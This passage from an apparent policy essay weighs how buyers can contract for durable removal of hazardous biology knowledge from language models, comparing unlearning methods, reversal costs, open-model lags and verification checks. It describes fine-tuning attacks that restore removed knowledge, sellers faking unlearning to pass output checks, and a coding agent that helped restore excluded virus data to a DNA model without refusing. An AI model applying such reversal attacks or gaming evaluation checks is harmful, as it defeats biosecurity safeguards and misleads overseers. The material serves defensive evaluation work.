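where θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to replace. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the copy starts from scratch. A higher α makes the knowledge harder to recover, but the repair takes more computing.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, which avoids the slow and expensive work of labelling the whole set. These results come from very small models and from tasks such as forgetting Korean or multiplication. On WMDP, with the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off.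 Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. This is plausible, but confirming it would require running the full repair.

For a large model, 60–80% of a training run is very expensive. But many developers already distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they could remove the hazardous knowledge just before distillation at little extra cost. A buyer who wants treated weights at a reasonable price should look for a seller who plans to do this.

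### TAR and its later tests

TAR, developed by Tamirisa and colleagues in 2024, was the best-known early attempt to make unlearning survive fine-tuning. They simulated an attacker during unlearning by repeatedly fine-tuning a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, then adjusting the real model so that the same attack would teach it as little as possible.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests a treated Llama-3-8B model against up to 26 attacks, mostly of 500 steps each. After the attacks, the model averaged 35.2% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 64.9% for a model treated with RMU and 70.5% for the untreated model. The treatment also lowered accuracy on knowledge it was meant to preserve, by an average of 10.6 points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The paper reports that the protection was uneven, especially against attacks that train a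 small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

Later studies were less favorable to TAR. *Deep Ignorance* left it out of its comparison, partly because two earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including a TAR model with weights published by its developers. It tried 40 settings for each attack and discarded any that reduced the model's general ability by more than a tenth. For every model, at least one attack raised harmful compliance above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it has lost knowledge, so it does not directly contradict TAR's biology scores.

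According to a review that Hossain and colleagues also cite, researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other people attack them. A buyer should therefore give less weight to a seller's measurement of how hard the unlearning is to reverse if no one else has tested it.

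### Unlearning or prevention

UNDO and TAR are unlearning methods, since they start from a model that has the knowledge. Filtering prevents learning, and so does Glarou and Jaggi's suppression, which works on a model as it trains. SGTM and GRAM are harder to classify, because the complete model learns the hazardous material before the developer deletes the part that holds it. Maiwald and colleagues class them as prevention. A buyer can get SGTM or GRAM only if the developer chose it before training started.

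A buyer who can wait for a new model should usually prefer prevention. It has held up better against fine-tuning, and filtering leaves much less that fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally restore. Few buyers could justify the price of a new training run for this purpose alone, but an agency that is already commissioning a model, or choosing between developers who are about to train one, can ask for filtering at a small fraction of that price.

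Prevention leaves a gap in the contract. A well-filtered model is nearly the same as one that never learned the material, so under the definition of reversal proposed earlier, its seller would owe nothing even if someone with the right papers taught it virology for $50. The buyer therefore needs a written promise about the cost of reversal that specifies the data, the computing and the level of recovery.

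The dollar figures below cover computing only and assume that the attacker already has the data.

| Method | What was tested | Cost to reverse | Possible on a finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, *Deep Ignorance* (prevention) | Language models, 6.9 billion parameters, biology | About $50 for 10,000 steps, perhaps more for full recovery | No |
| Filtering, Maiwald and colleagues (prevention) | Protein models, up to 3 billion parameters, viral proteins | $47–79 for the largest | No |
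| Filtering with suppression, Glarou and Jaggi (prevention) | Language models, up to 1 billion parameters, medicine | 2.09 million tokens, about four cents | No |
| SGTM, Shilov and colleagues (prevention, by deleting a reserved part) | Language model, 254 million parameters, biology | 92 million tokens of biology, about a dollar | No |
| GRAM, Roland and colleagues (prevention, by deleting modules) | Language models, up to 5 billion parameters, virology and three other subjects | Similar to filtering in an attack with 0.5 million tokens | No |
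| UNDO, Lee and colleagues (unlearning) | Small models, Korean and arithmetic; Gemma-2-2B, WMDP | Close to filtering in the small models; higher than ordinary unlearning on WMDP | Yes, for up to 60–80% of the computing of retraining |
| TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues (unlearning) | Llama-3-8B, WMDP | More than 500 steps for most attacks in its developers' tests; less in later tests | Yes, with a marked loss of general ability |

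## How long the unlearning must last

Carbon markets count durability in years because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. *A framework for assessing the climate value of temporary carbon storage* (Cullenward, 2023) reports that about 41% of a release remains in the air after 100 years and about 20% after 10,000. Stored carbon that escapes after a century therefore does nearly as much harm as if it had been released at the start.

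No comparable number of years applies to a model. Its weights do not decay, but chips may get cheaper, researchers publish better attacks, and AI agents can do work that used to need a specialist. An unlearning contract should therefore define its horizon by the cost of reversal and treat any conversion into years as a forecast.

### A horizon set by cost

Suppose reversing the unlearning costs C today, and this cost halves every h years. After t years it will be C × 2^(−t/h). Let K be the floor, the lowest cost at which the buyer still considers the protection worth having. The horizon T is the time until the cost falls to the floor:

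T = h × log₂(C ÷ K).

For example, if C = $100,000 and K = $10,000, the cost has to fall tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings. The horizon is 3.3 years if the cost halves every year, and 1.7 years if it halves every six months.

Because the formula is logarithmic, doubling the initial cost of reversal adds only one halving time to the horizon. A method that makes reversal 20 times more expensive adds about 4.3 halving times, or a little over two years if the cost halves every six months. The result is negative when C is below K, which means the protection was inadequate on delivery day. With a $10,000 floor, this would apply to the largest filtered protein model, which cost under $80 in computing to restore, unless data and skill brought the total up to the floor.

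Those other costs need not fall at the same rate as the cost of computing. If suitable training text costs $20,000 to assemble and that cost never falls, the total cannot reach a $10,000 floor, however cheap chips become. But if somebody puts the text online, the $20,000 cost disappears at once. The parties should estimate the costs of computing, data and skill separately, and use a single halving time only as a rough summary.

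### How fast the cost falls

Chip rental is the easiest part to look up, and much of it has recently become more expensive. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post online. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest generation of chips, and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100. Only the oldest group got cheaper, falling from $1.77 to $1.06, which implies a halving time of almost three years. Most chips are rented under longer contracts with unposted prices, but those prices rose too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the price of a fixed job may still have fallen, though probably not by half each year.

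Estimates that include better software show much faster progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because of competition and better hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, gives three estimates of the gain from better algorithms alone, with halving times of six, seven and a half, and eight months. The title of another post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, refers to a sixtyfold annual gain, which would be a halving time of about two months.

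These faster estimates probably overstate how quickly reversal gets cheaper. They mostly describe the price of reaching a certain score, which a developer can lower by switching to a newer, smaller model. Someone who wants to restore a particular treated model has to run that model at its full size, so better algorithms help only if they make fine-tuning itself more efficient.

The skill needed to reverse unlearning may be falling faster than the other requirements. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe an experiment on Evo 2, an open model of DNA sequences whose developers had left certain viruses out of its training data for safety. Black, an expert, had earlier spent several weeks partly restoring what the model lacked. In March 2026, Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, did similar work in one weekend for about $760,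 using a coding agent that never refused to help.

The comparison makes the agent look somewhat more capable than it is. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer, and another team had since published training code that Black did not have. The model clearly improved on the viruses it was trained on, but its improvement on a small set of other viruses was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues also consider the model's misuse risk low, because better models are already public. Still, they report that the agent did "all the hard parts," and agents cost little to run. Teran (2026) likewise finds in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that coding agents are lowering the barriers to computational biology.

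The price of an agent's work is dropping. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares the cost of cybersecurity tasks that two models of similar skill could both solve reliably. The closed model, Opus 4.5, cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28 at advertised prices. This 45-fold difference applies to cybersecurity tasks, not to reversing unlearning.

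The table applies each rate to the example, in which the cost has to fall from $100,000 to $10,000.

| Evidence | Halving time | Horizon in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*: computing for a given ability | About 2 months | 7 months |
| *The Price of Progress*: price of a given benchmark score | 3.6 to 5.2 months | 1 to 1.4 years |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*: three estimates for algorithms | 6 to 8 months | 1.7 to 2.2 years |
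| Sarı: hourly rent of the oldest chips | 2.8 years | About 9 years |
| Sarı: hourly rent of chips from 2020 to 2023 | None, since the price rose | No end |

The same contract could therefore last seven months or indefinitely, depending on which trend its drafters believe. None of these sources measures how the cost of reversing unlearning changes over time. Six months seems a sensible planning figure because skill is getting cheaper quickly, even though chips are not, but this is a judgment.

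The parties can replace the estimate of h with a measurement once they have repeated the same attack. If reversal costs $100,000 at signing and $60,000 a year later, then h is 1 ÷ log₂(100,000 ÷ 60,000), or about 1.4 years, and 3.5 years of the horizon remain. However, a trend based on two measurements is unreliable, and the cost may drop suddenly. In the example, a new attack that cut the cost tenfold would use up the whole horizon the day it was published.

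### Why one success is enough

A restored copy of an open-weight model can spread, because whoever made it can put it online for others to download instead of repeating the attack. Forest carbon is different, since a fire in one forest leaves the carbon in other forests where it is. AISI points out that people can redistribute open models and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

The chance that somebody succeeds is therefore far higher than the chance that any one person does. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.5% chance of restoring the knowledge, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Not everyone who succeeds will share the result, and a government or criminal group might have good reason to keep it private. But many open models already have public "uncensored" versions with the trained refusals removed, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight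 LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes.

A buyer of an open-weight model should therefore base the floor on the most capable attacker the model is likely to face, not the typical one. Wallace and colleagues did something similar when OpenAI was deciding whether to release its open model gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

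A floor at this level makes the seller's task much harder. Rearranging the formula gives the cost of reversal a seller must achieve at the start:

C = K × 2^(T/h).

With a floor of $1 million and a horizon of three years, reversal would have to cost $8 million on delivery day if the cost halves yearly, and $64 million if it halves every six months. For many models, training a replacement might cost less than $64 million, and nobody would pay more to reverse the unlearning than to train a replacement. The most expensive attack with a known computing cost came to about $760. On present evidence, nobody knows how to protect an open-weight model against a well-funded attacker for three years, even if a seller offers that protection.

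A buyer could respond by setting a lower floor and treating the purchase as protection against casual misuse. This is reasonable if the buyer accepts that the protection may end when the first restored copy appears online. Websites can slow the spread of such copies by removing them, but they cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

The floor can be lower for a closed model, closer to what an ordinary customer might spend. If a customer restores virology knowledge by fine-tuning through the API, the altered copy stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can find and delete it. One customer's success doesn't help the next unless the first publishes the method or somebody steals the weights.

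### When an untreated model catches up

The horizon can also end while the unlearning is intact. Once anyone can download an untreated model of equal ability, someone looking for hazardous knowledge doesn't need to attack the treated one, so further durability prevents little harm. If L is the time until such a model appears, the useful horizon is the smaller of T and L.

For a closed model at the frontier, L has recently been a matter of months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a single index designed to track models over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give broadly similar lags:

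| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

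*How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. A buyer who wants a cautious estimate of how long protection might matter should therefore use the longer lag.

If L is under a year, much of the uncertainty about h doesn't matter. In the $100,000 example, even the fastest rate in the earlier table gives seven months of protection, about as long as it takes an open rival to arrive. A buyer who paid extra for a three-year guarantee would probably get little benefit from the last two years.

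Open-weight models have even less time, because they compete with other open models from the day of release. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Amazon's Ergo by about three months. If Kimi's developer had removed a hazardous ability from it, an untreated open model of equal general ability would presumably have followed within about three months, or sooner if another developer was closer than Amazon. For any open model that is not the leader, L may already be zero.

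The required duration is zero for much of the knowledge that the WMDP biology questions test, because open models that have not undergone unlearning already answer most of the questions correctly. That weakens the case for paying to remove the same facts from another model. The case is stronger for abilities that open models do not yet have, such as planning and troubleshooting a long series of experiments, but researchers have much less evidence that unlearning can remove those abilities.

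When deciding whether to release gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to how much it would add to what people could already download. After deliberately fine-tuning it for biology, they found that it scored within the margin of error of the best open models, or slightly ahead. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model scored at or near the level of the version they planned to release. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, a series of small additions can produce a dangerous model.

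Two uncertainties make L hard to write into a contract. First, a model can match another's general score and still have less knowledge of virology. AISI warns against using its cybersecurity results to draw inferences about other abilities. Second, the rival model may also have had some treatment of its own. OpenAI, for example, reduced the amount of biology in some of gpt-oss's training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that a full open-source definition requires. The certifier would therefore have to test the rival directly, using the same hazardous questions and the same relearning budget.

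### Whether buyers can slow the rivals

A buyer might reply that L is not fixed. Filtering adds little to the cost of a training run, so a group of governments or companies could pay several leading developers to do it. An untreated rival would then appear only when a developer they had not paid caught up.

How much time this gains depends almost entirely on which developers don't take part. On Raschka's figures, treating every American open model would gain no time, because an untreated Chinese model is already ahead. Treating every Chinese one would gain about three months, until an untreated American model reached the same level. Treating both could gain much more, but the developers that are hardest to recruit would have to join.

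Treating one model protects almost nobody if ten equally capable models remain untreated, whereas a ton of carbon that one company stores cools the planet slightly whether or not its competitors store anything. Coordination among buyers can only delay the spread of hazardous abilities that no open model has yet, because it cannot remove knowledge from untreated models that people have already downloaded. A buyers' group would therefore do best to concentrate on those abilities.

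The reply therefore works in principle, but with a single purchase the first buyer would mostly be paying for experience with methods, tests and contracts, which a larger group could then use. That experience may be worth the money, as with early purchases of carbon removal, but the buyer should not count it as harm prevented.

### The argument over temporary carbon storage

If unlearning lasts only months or a few years, the buyer must decide whether the time gained is worth paying for. Carbon researchers have debated the same question about temporary carbon storage for decades. Arcusa and Lackner (2025), in *Carbon sequestration ought to be permanent on climate-relevant timescales*, take the strict view that storage should last more than 10,000 years. They base this on fairness between generations and the principle that polluters should pay. In an earlier preprint, *Intergenerational equity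 and responsibility*, they object that short guarantees free the emitter and the storage operator from responsibility for what happens later.

They do not insist that a single store last the whole time. A sequence of temporary stores would also do, provided that somebody guarantees each replacement. *Permanence is cheap* works out the price. If storage costs P₀ and has to be bought again every 50 years, and α is the share of today's price that a buyer must set aside now for the next purchase, the total is

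P = P₀(1 + α + α² + …) = P₀ ÷ (1 − α).

At a discount rate of 5% a year, α is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, so permanent storage costs only about 8% more than 50 years of it. The calculation assumes that the same storage will be available at a similar price in 50 years, and that whoever holds the money will still exist and spend it as promised.

*Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits* (Balmford, Keshav and colleagues, 2023) values temporary carbon storage using the social cost of carbon, which is the total future damage from emitting one extra ton, in today's money. Storing a ton permanently is worth that whole amount. Storing it temporarily is worth that amount minus the damage from the later release, also in today's money. The credit's "equivalent permanence" is the temporary value divided by the permanent one.

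Suppose a ton released today does $100 of damage, and that this figure rises by 2% a year. A release after 40 years would do about $221 of damage, equivalent to $68 today at a 3% discount rate. Storing the ton for 40 years is therefore worth $32, and its equivalent permanence is 0.32. A buyer would need about three such credits to match one permanent ton. Balmford and colleagues calculate values between 0.26 and 0.39 for three typical forest projects, using deliberately pessimistic forecasts.

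They defend the approach with an analogy. Suppose a government wants people born after 2050 to live to 100. A treatment that gives someone alive today one more year does not help meet that target, but most people would still want the year.

Cullenward replies that the climate target matters because governments have agreed to limit peak warming. Storing carbon does not lower that peak, and may raise it, if the carbon returns to the air before temperatures stabilise. He cites scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, in which net carbon dioxide emissions typically reach zero between 2050 and 2055, so a ten-year soil contract signed today would end far too early. Even a century may be too short if buyers use temporary storage to justify continued emissions. Brunner, Hausfather and Knutti calculated that balancing six billion tons of yearly emissions with 100-year storage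 would add 1.1°C by 2500 compared with permanent storage, according to EcoWatch's *1000 year carbon sequestration strategies necessary to limit global heating scientists say*.

Much of the disagreement is about the credit's purpose. Cullenward accepts that temporary storage can be valuable as an extra contribution if it lasts beyond peak warming. He rejects it as compensation for fossil emissions, because their effects are practically permanent. Burke and Schenuit (2024) similarly want to limit how freely companies can swap one kind of removal for another, or for fossil emissions. Balmford and colleagues' method permits such swaps at an exchange rate that depends heavily on discounting. They acknowledge that their credits become substantially more expensive at discount rates below 2%. Cullenward has the better case on compensation, because buying three temporary tons still leaves future generations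 with all the carbon.

### Whether gained time is worth buying

CDR.fyi (2024), which covers the carbon removal market, names three conditions that could make temporary storage acceptable: somebody replaces it when it expires, the harm from warming shrinks with time, or future harm counts for less. These conditions are also a useful test of short-lived unlearning.

Replacement works only for a closed model, whose developer can treat the weights again and serve the new version to everyone. At a 5% discount rate, repeating the treatment every year forever would add 20 times the price of the first one, compared with the 8% surcharge for carbon stored in 50-year blocks. But models go out of date quickly, so a buyer would need only a few renewals. Three annual treatments would cost about 2.9 times the price of one. Once a copy of an open-weight model has been shared, no payment can make the knowledge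 in it inaccessible again. The seller could fund some other safety measure as compensation, but this would not replace the unlearning.

Discounting future harm does little to justify short-lived unlearning. At 3% a year, harm postponed by 3.3 years still counts for about 91% of its original weight, so anyone who values short-lived unlearning has to believe that the delay itself prevents harm.

If each year of access to the knowledge carries some risk of an attack, three years without access removes three years of risk, much like the extra year of life in Balmford and colleagues' analogy. The harm may also shrink in the meantime, because defenders can prepare. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for cybersecurity teams, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. In carbon markets, Workweek (2023) makes a similar argument for 50-year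 storage, which gives technology time to improve.

In biology, one possible use of the time is to introduce screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that suppliers do not unknowingly ship parts of a dangerous virus. Righetti and colleagues recommend such screening partly because it would be harder for coding agents to get around than a filter on training data. Teran reports that the first serious bipartisan bill to make screening mandatory in the United States appeared in spring 2026. If mandatory screening were two years away, unlearning that lasted 18 months would reduce risk for that period but leave a six-month gap before the defence was ready. This resembles Cullenward's point about peak warming, except that the 18 months without the hazard would still have value. A buyer could base the durability threshold on the date of a specific defence instead of a round number of years.

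The delay could also increase the harm, because cheaper laboratory automation and more capable agents may make the same knowledge more dangerous in 2029 than in 2026. If a rival model that has not undergone unlearning appears after four months, the buyer gets at most four months of protection, even if the contract guarantees more.

Cullenward's distinction between contribution and compensation applies well to unlearning. Short-lived unlearning is worth paying for when a developer would release the model openly anyway, because it may prevent some misuse and is unlikely to add any. It is a poor reason to release a model that would otherwise have stayed closed. The release is permanent, as the warming from fossil carbon practically is, so a safeguard that lasts 18 months does not compensate for it. An exception applies when equally capable models that have not undergone unlearning are already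 public, since releasing another would add little risk. A developer who relies on this exception should have to show that such models are available now, because accepting a forecast that they will appear in a few months would let each developer use the others' plans as an excuse.

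## Testing the claim and repeating the test

A seller who is paid when a model passes a test has an incentive to make it pass, even if the knowledge remains. Some sellers may cheat, and others may adjust a method until the score drops without checking whether the knowledge is gone. Honest attempts can also fail. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) ran twelve published unlearning methods on the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. At the settings used, three of them left the model almost unchanged, and its score on the WMDP questions moved by less than 1% of its starting value.

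Sellers can also choose whichever test makes their results look best. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) warns of this risk, because researchers share no definition of forgetting and a model can pass one test while failing another. The contract should therefore name the test before the seller starts work.

### Why the answers are not enough

The simplest check, asking the model questions and looking at its answers, can establish little. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (November 2026), Zhou, Zhu and Liu built deceptive submissions for image classifiers. These answered as an unlearned model would, although the internal computation behind the answers had not changed. Three output checks accepted 97.0% of the fakes when the request was to forget a whole class of images, and 97.7% when it was to forget individual images. The checks used different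 statistics, but all relied on the final answer, which the provider controls, so another statistic of the same kind would probably do no better.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the internal responses of the original and treated models. The tester feeds both models the same images from the forget set and records four things: which units respond, how far each image's representation has moved, whether its nearest neighbours are the same, and how closely similar images surround it. The tester repeats this on matched images that the model should have kept. The treated model passes only if at least two of the four measures changed more on the forget set than chance would explain. This check rejected over 99% of the fakes and correctly passed 98.9% of genuine class deletions and 94.9% of genuine image deletions.

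The check was less strict with partial deletions. When the researchers carried out only three quarters of a request, it still accepted 84% of class deletions and 65% of image deletions. It also depends on the tester getting genuine readings from inside the model, and it does not establish which model the provider later puts into service.

The larger problem for a buyer of hazard removal is that a seller can easily change a model's internal activity. RMU scrambles that activity on hazardous text, so it would probably pass a language-model version of this check, yet a few passages of text can undo it. The comparison is good at catching a seller who did nothing, but much worse at catching one who used a method that hides knowledge instead of removing it.

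### Audits of a formal guarantee

A seller's (ε, δ) certificate is a mathematical claim that a tester can try to disprove. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) describes a way to do this. The auditor divides some of the data into batches, trains a model on the retain set and a random half of the batches, then uses the seller's method to unlearn that half. The auditor then examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches it was trained on. If the unlearning were perfect, the auditor would be right half the time. A higher success rate implies a minimum value for ε, with 95% confidence.

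In the audit, a method whose certificate assumes a convex training problem failed on an ordinary image network, which is not convex. Its minimum ε there was 142.5. Koloskova and colleagues set ε to 1, and a guarantee at 142.5 limits almost nothing. The seller of such a method could show a buyer a correct proof that did not apply to the buyer's model.

Passing the audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. For the noisy fine-tuning method of Koloskova and colleagues, the audit found a minimum ε of about zero at every setting, even with a claimed ε of 100,000, which guarantees practically nothing. Results also vary with the data. For gradient ascent followed by ordinary fine-tuning, the audit's result was 79.5 on images but 0.17 on Shakespeare's plays.

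The audit requires many rounds of training and unlearning. For the noisy method, the researchers used six batches, and there are 20 ways to choose three of them. With 50 practice runs for each choice and 100 scored runs in total, the audit needs about 1,100 rounds. This is feasible for a small image network, but no developer will train a large language model 1,100 times. The audit also tests the method, not the particular file the buyer receives.

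### Proof that the seller followed the procedure

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, use it to prove that a developer retrained a model without certain data. The developer first publishes a commitment to the training data, a kind of sealed fingerprint that fixes the contents without showing them. Each item carries a bit, which is 1 if the item counts in training and 0 if it does not. To delete an item, the developer sets its bit to 0, retrains, and proves that the new model came from exactly that calculation. In later rounds the developer must combine the new bits with the old ones by the rule

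b_new = b_old AND b_requested,

so an item that was once deleted can never quietly return.

Wang and colleagues timed the proof of a single training step on a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. The proof took 0.94 seconds to produce and 0.2 seconds to check. Proving time rises in proportion to the number of steps, and training a language model takes a great many steps on a network hundreds of millions of times larger.

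Proving a quick edit is more practical than proving a full retraining. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can have its customers' devices remove something from their private versions of a model without seeing those versions. Each device sets the weights the company names to zero and applies a fixed correction to limit the damage, and a proof confirms both steps. For an image model, the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory. In *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026), an authority recovers a hidden key from the released weights and compares it with the key for the promised treatment. This has been done only on image classifiers so far.

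These proofs rule out some frauds, such as skipping the work or treating a different model. But a seller could prove that it applied RMU to the agency's virology model, and five passages of biology may still bring the knowledge back, because the proof doesn't show that RMU works. Proof of retraining has a similar gap, because textbooks in the retained data may overlap with the deleted papers.

A dishonest developer can exploit that overlap. Maheri and colleagues point out that earlier proofs of retraining let the developer choose retained examples whose effect on the weights imitates that of the deleted ones. Wang and colleagues draw the examples with verifiable randomness so the developer can't choose them, but near-duplicates can still preserve the influence of deleted data. They can detect these duplicates but leave open what to do about them, because removing them may infringe someone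 else's rights.

Procedural proof would be worth more to the buyer of a filtered model, because that buyer is paying for a procedure, the exclusion of certain documents from the training data. Such proofs are currently too expensive to produce, so the buyer will have to rely on inspecting the developer's records.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Cost or assumption | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
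| Answers only | The model answers like an unlearned one | Cheap; works through an API | Whether anything changed inside |
| Internal comparison (Zhou and colleagues) | Activity on the forget set changed more than on retained material | Seconds on a small image model; needs honest internal readings | Whether the change removed anything |
| Statistical audit (Sarmasarkar and colleagues) | Little, though a failure disproves the claimed ε | Up to about 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning | The file actually delivered |
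| Cryptographic proof (Wang and colleagues; Maheri and colleagues) | The seller ran the stated procedure | Tiny networks for retraining; two hours for an edit to an image model | Whether the procedure works |
| Relearning test on the weights (Deeb and Roger) | Named attacks failed within a named budget | The tester needs the weights | Stronger or later attacks |

In the comparison by Xue and colleagues, every kind of check with a formal guarantee needs access to the model's internals and scales badly. They add that checks on large language models are mostly limited to behaviour because the models are so big and expensive to train, and that the results are hard to validate without a retrained model for comparison. So for hazardous knowledge, the relearning test should decide whether the buyer accepts the model, and the other checks can provide supporting evidence.

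### The acceptance test

An independent tester needs a copy of the weights, a set of questions the seller has never seen, and permission to attack the model in any way the agreed budget allows. The questions should test independent facts. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP because some of its questions test skills and others depend on the same piece of information.

Suppose the tester has 600 such questions in five groups of 120. The tester fine-tunes the model on four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this with a different test group each time until all five have been used. Doing this would have given Deeb and Roger 785 answers instead of 314 from the same questions, with a little more computing.

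The test should include several families of attack, since each has defeated some method that resisted others:

- Fine-tuning on related facts, both by adjusting all the weights and by training a small set of added ones, which was a weak point of TAR.
- Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, such as judging pairs of sentences, which restored what NPO had suppressed.
- Attacks without training, including reworded questions and, if the original model is available, cancelling the shift in internal activity that the unlearning caused.
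- Compression to the common low-precision formats.

Each fine-tuning run could last up to 10,000 steps, with scores recorded along the way, because a hardened model may resist only short attacks, as QwQ did. The result that counts is the worst one for the seller:

score = max over attacks a of A(a),

where A(a) is the model's accuracy on the held-out questions after attack a. Deeb and Roger define the unlearner's goal in much the same way, as minimising the accuracy that the best attack can recover. The tester should choose the learning rate and other settings on separate practice questions. Otherwise, picking the best of many runs will turn lucky guesses into apparent knowledge.

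### Where to set the pass mark

A model that knows nothing will average 25% on four-option questions, but its score on any one test will vary. With 157 questions, the size of one of Deeb and Roger's groups, the 95% range is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 157) = 0.068,

or about 7 points either way. If the pass mark were 25%, nearly half of all perfectly treated models would fail. A mark of 32% would pass almost all of them, but it would also pass more than a fifth of models whose true score is 35%. A model with a true score of 35% knows about 13% of the answers and guesses the rest.

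Suppose the parties agree that 35% is unacceptable, and that a model at that level should have at most a 5% chance of passing any one attack. The table gives the highest passing score for three test sizes.

| Questions | Usual range for a model that knows nothing | Highest passing score | Chance that this model fails one attack | Chance that it fails at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 18–32% | 44 right (28.0%) | 17% | About 50% |
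| 314 | 20–30% | 95 right (30.3%) | 1.3% | 5% |
| 600 | 21–29% | 190 right (31.7%) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The figures in the last column are correct only if luck on one attack is independent of luck on the others. The attacks share questions, so the true figures for the smaller tests are probably somewhat lower. Even so, 157 questions are too few, because an honest seller would have roughly even odds of failing and would either refuse the contract or charge for the risk. If clues in the wording raise the never-learned baseline above 25%, the marks should rise with it.

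The model must also remain useful. Deeb and Roger's 5% limit on lost retain-set accuracy is a reasonable starting point, but accuracy on a broad retain set may not reflect damage to subjects close to the hazardous one. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, RMU cut Llama's accuracy by 48% on hazardous questions and by 28% on neighbouring subjects (virology, college biology and computer security). The contract needs a separate limit on lost accuracy in neighbouring subjects.

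Without this check, a method could score well on the test by wrecking the model. Gradient ascent and two other methods damaged the model so badly that relearning recovered at most 1.2 percentage points. On the relearning score alone, they would look like the most durable methods in the study.

### How often to test again

If reversals are spread evenly over time, the average delay before a test finds one is half the interval between tests. That is 1.5 months with quarterly tests and 6 months with yearly ones. Carbon projects must submit monitoring reports every one to five years, which implies an average delay of 6 to 30 months, although they must also report fires and other events as they occur.

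The testing intervals used in carbon contracts are too long for most models. If a rival open model that has not undergone unlearning is likely to be released within four to ten months, a yearly test may come after the protection has stopped mattering. With yearly tests, the average delay in detecting a reversal is six months, which is a third of an 18-month contract. Quarterly tests reduce the average delay to a month and a half, or a twelfth of the contract.

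Repeating a test is less informative for a model than for a forest. A forest changes between visits, but the weights in a treated file stay the same, so the same attacks with the same settings will give nearly the same score every time. Meanwhile, people learn new ways to attack the model. Each re-test therefore has to include the best attacks published since the last one, within the agreed budget, or the buyer is paying to measure the same thing again.

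A sensible schedule would combine a short quarterly review with a full test each year. In the review, the certifier would read the new research and run the most promising new attacks. Xue and colleagues suggest a similar approach for deletion requests, with simple checks for routine cases and more demanding ones for those that matter most.

New attacks do not arrive evenly, though, so some events should trigger a test at once:

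- **A new technique.** Somebody publishes a way to restore knowledge in any model treated by the same or a closely related method. The certifier should start testing within 30 days.
- **A fall in cost.** The estimated cost to reverse has halved since the last test. In the earlier example, with a cost of $100,000 and a floor of $10,000, one halving uses up about 30% of the horizon.
- **A new version.** The developer changes the file in any way, including by compressing it or training it further.
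- **An untreated rival.** An open model appears to match the treated one. The certifier should test the rival on the same questions, and if it does match, the buyer may want to stop paying for tests.

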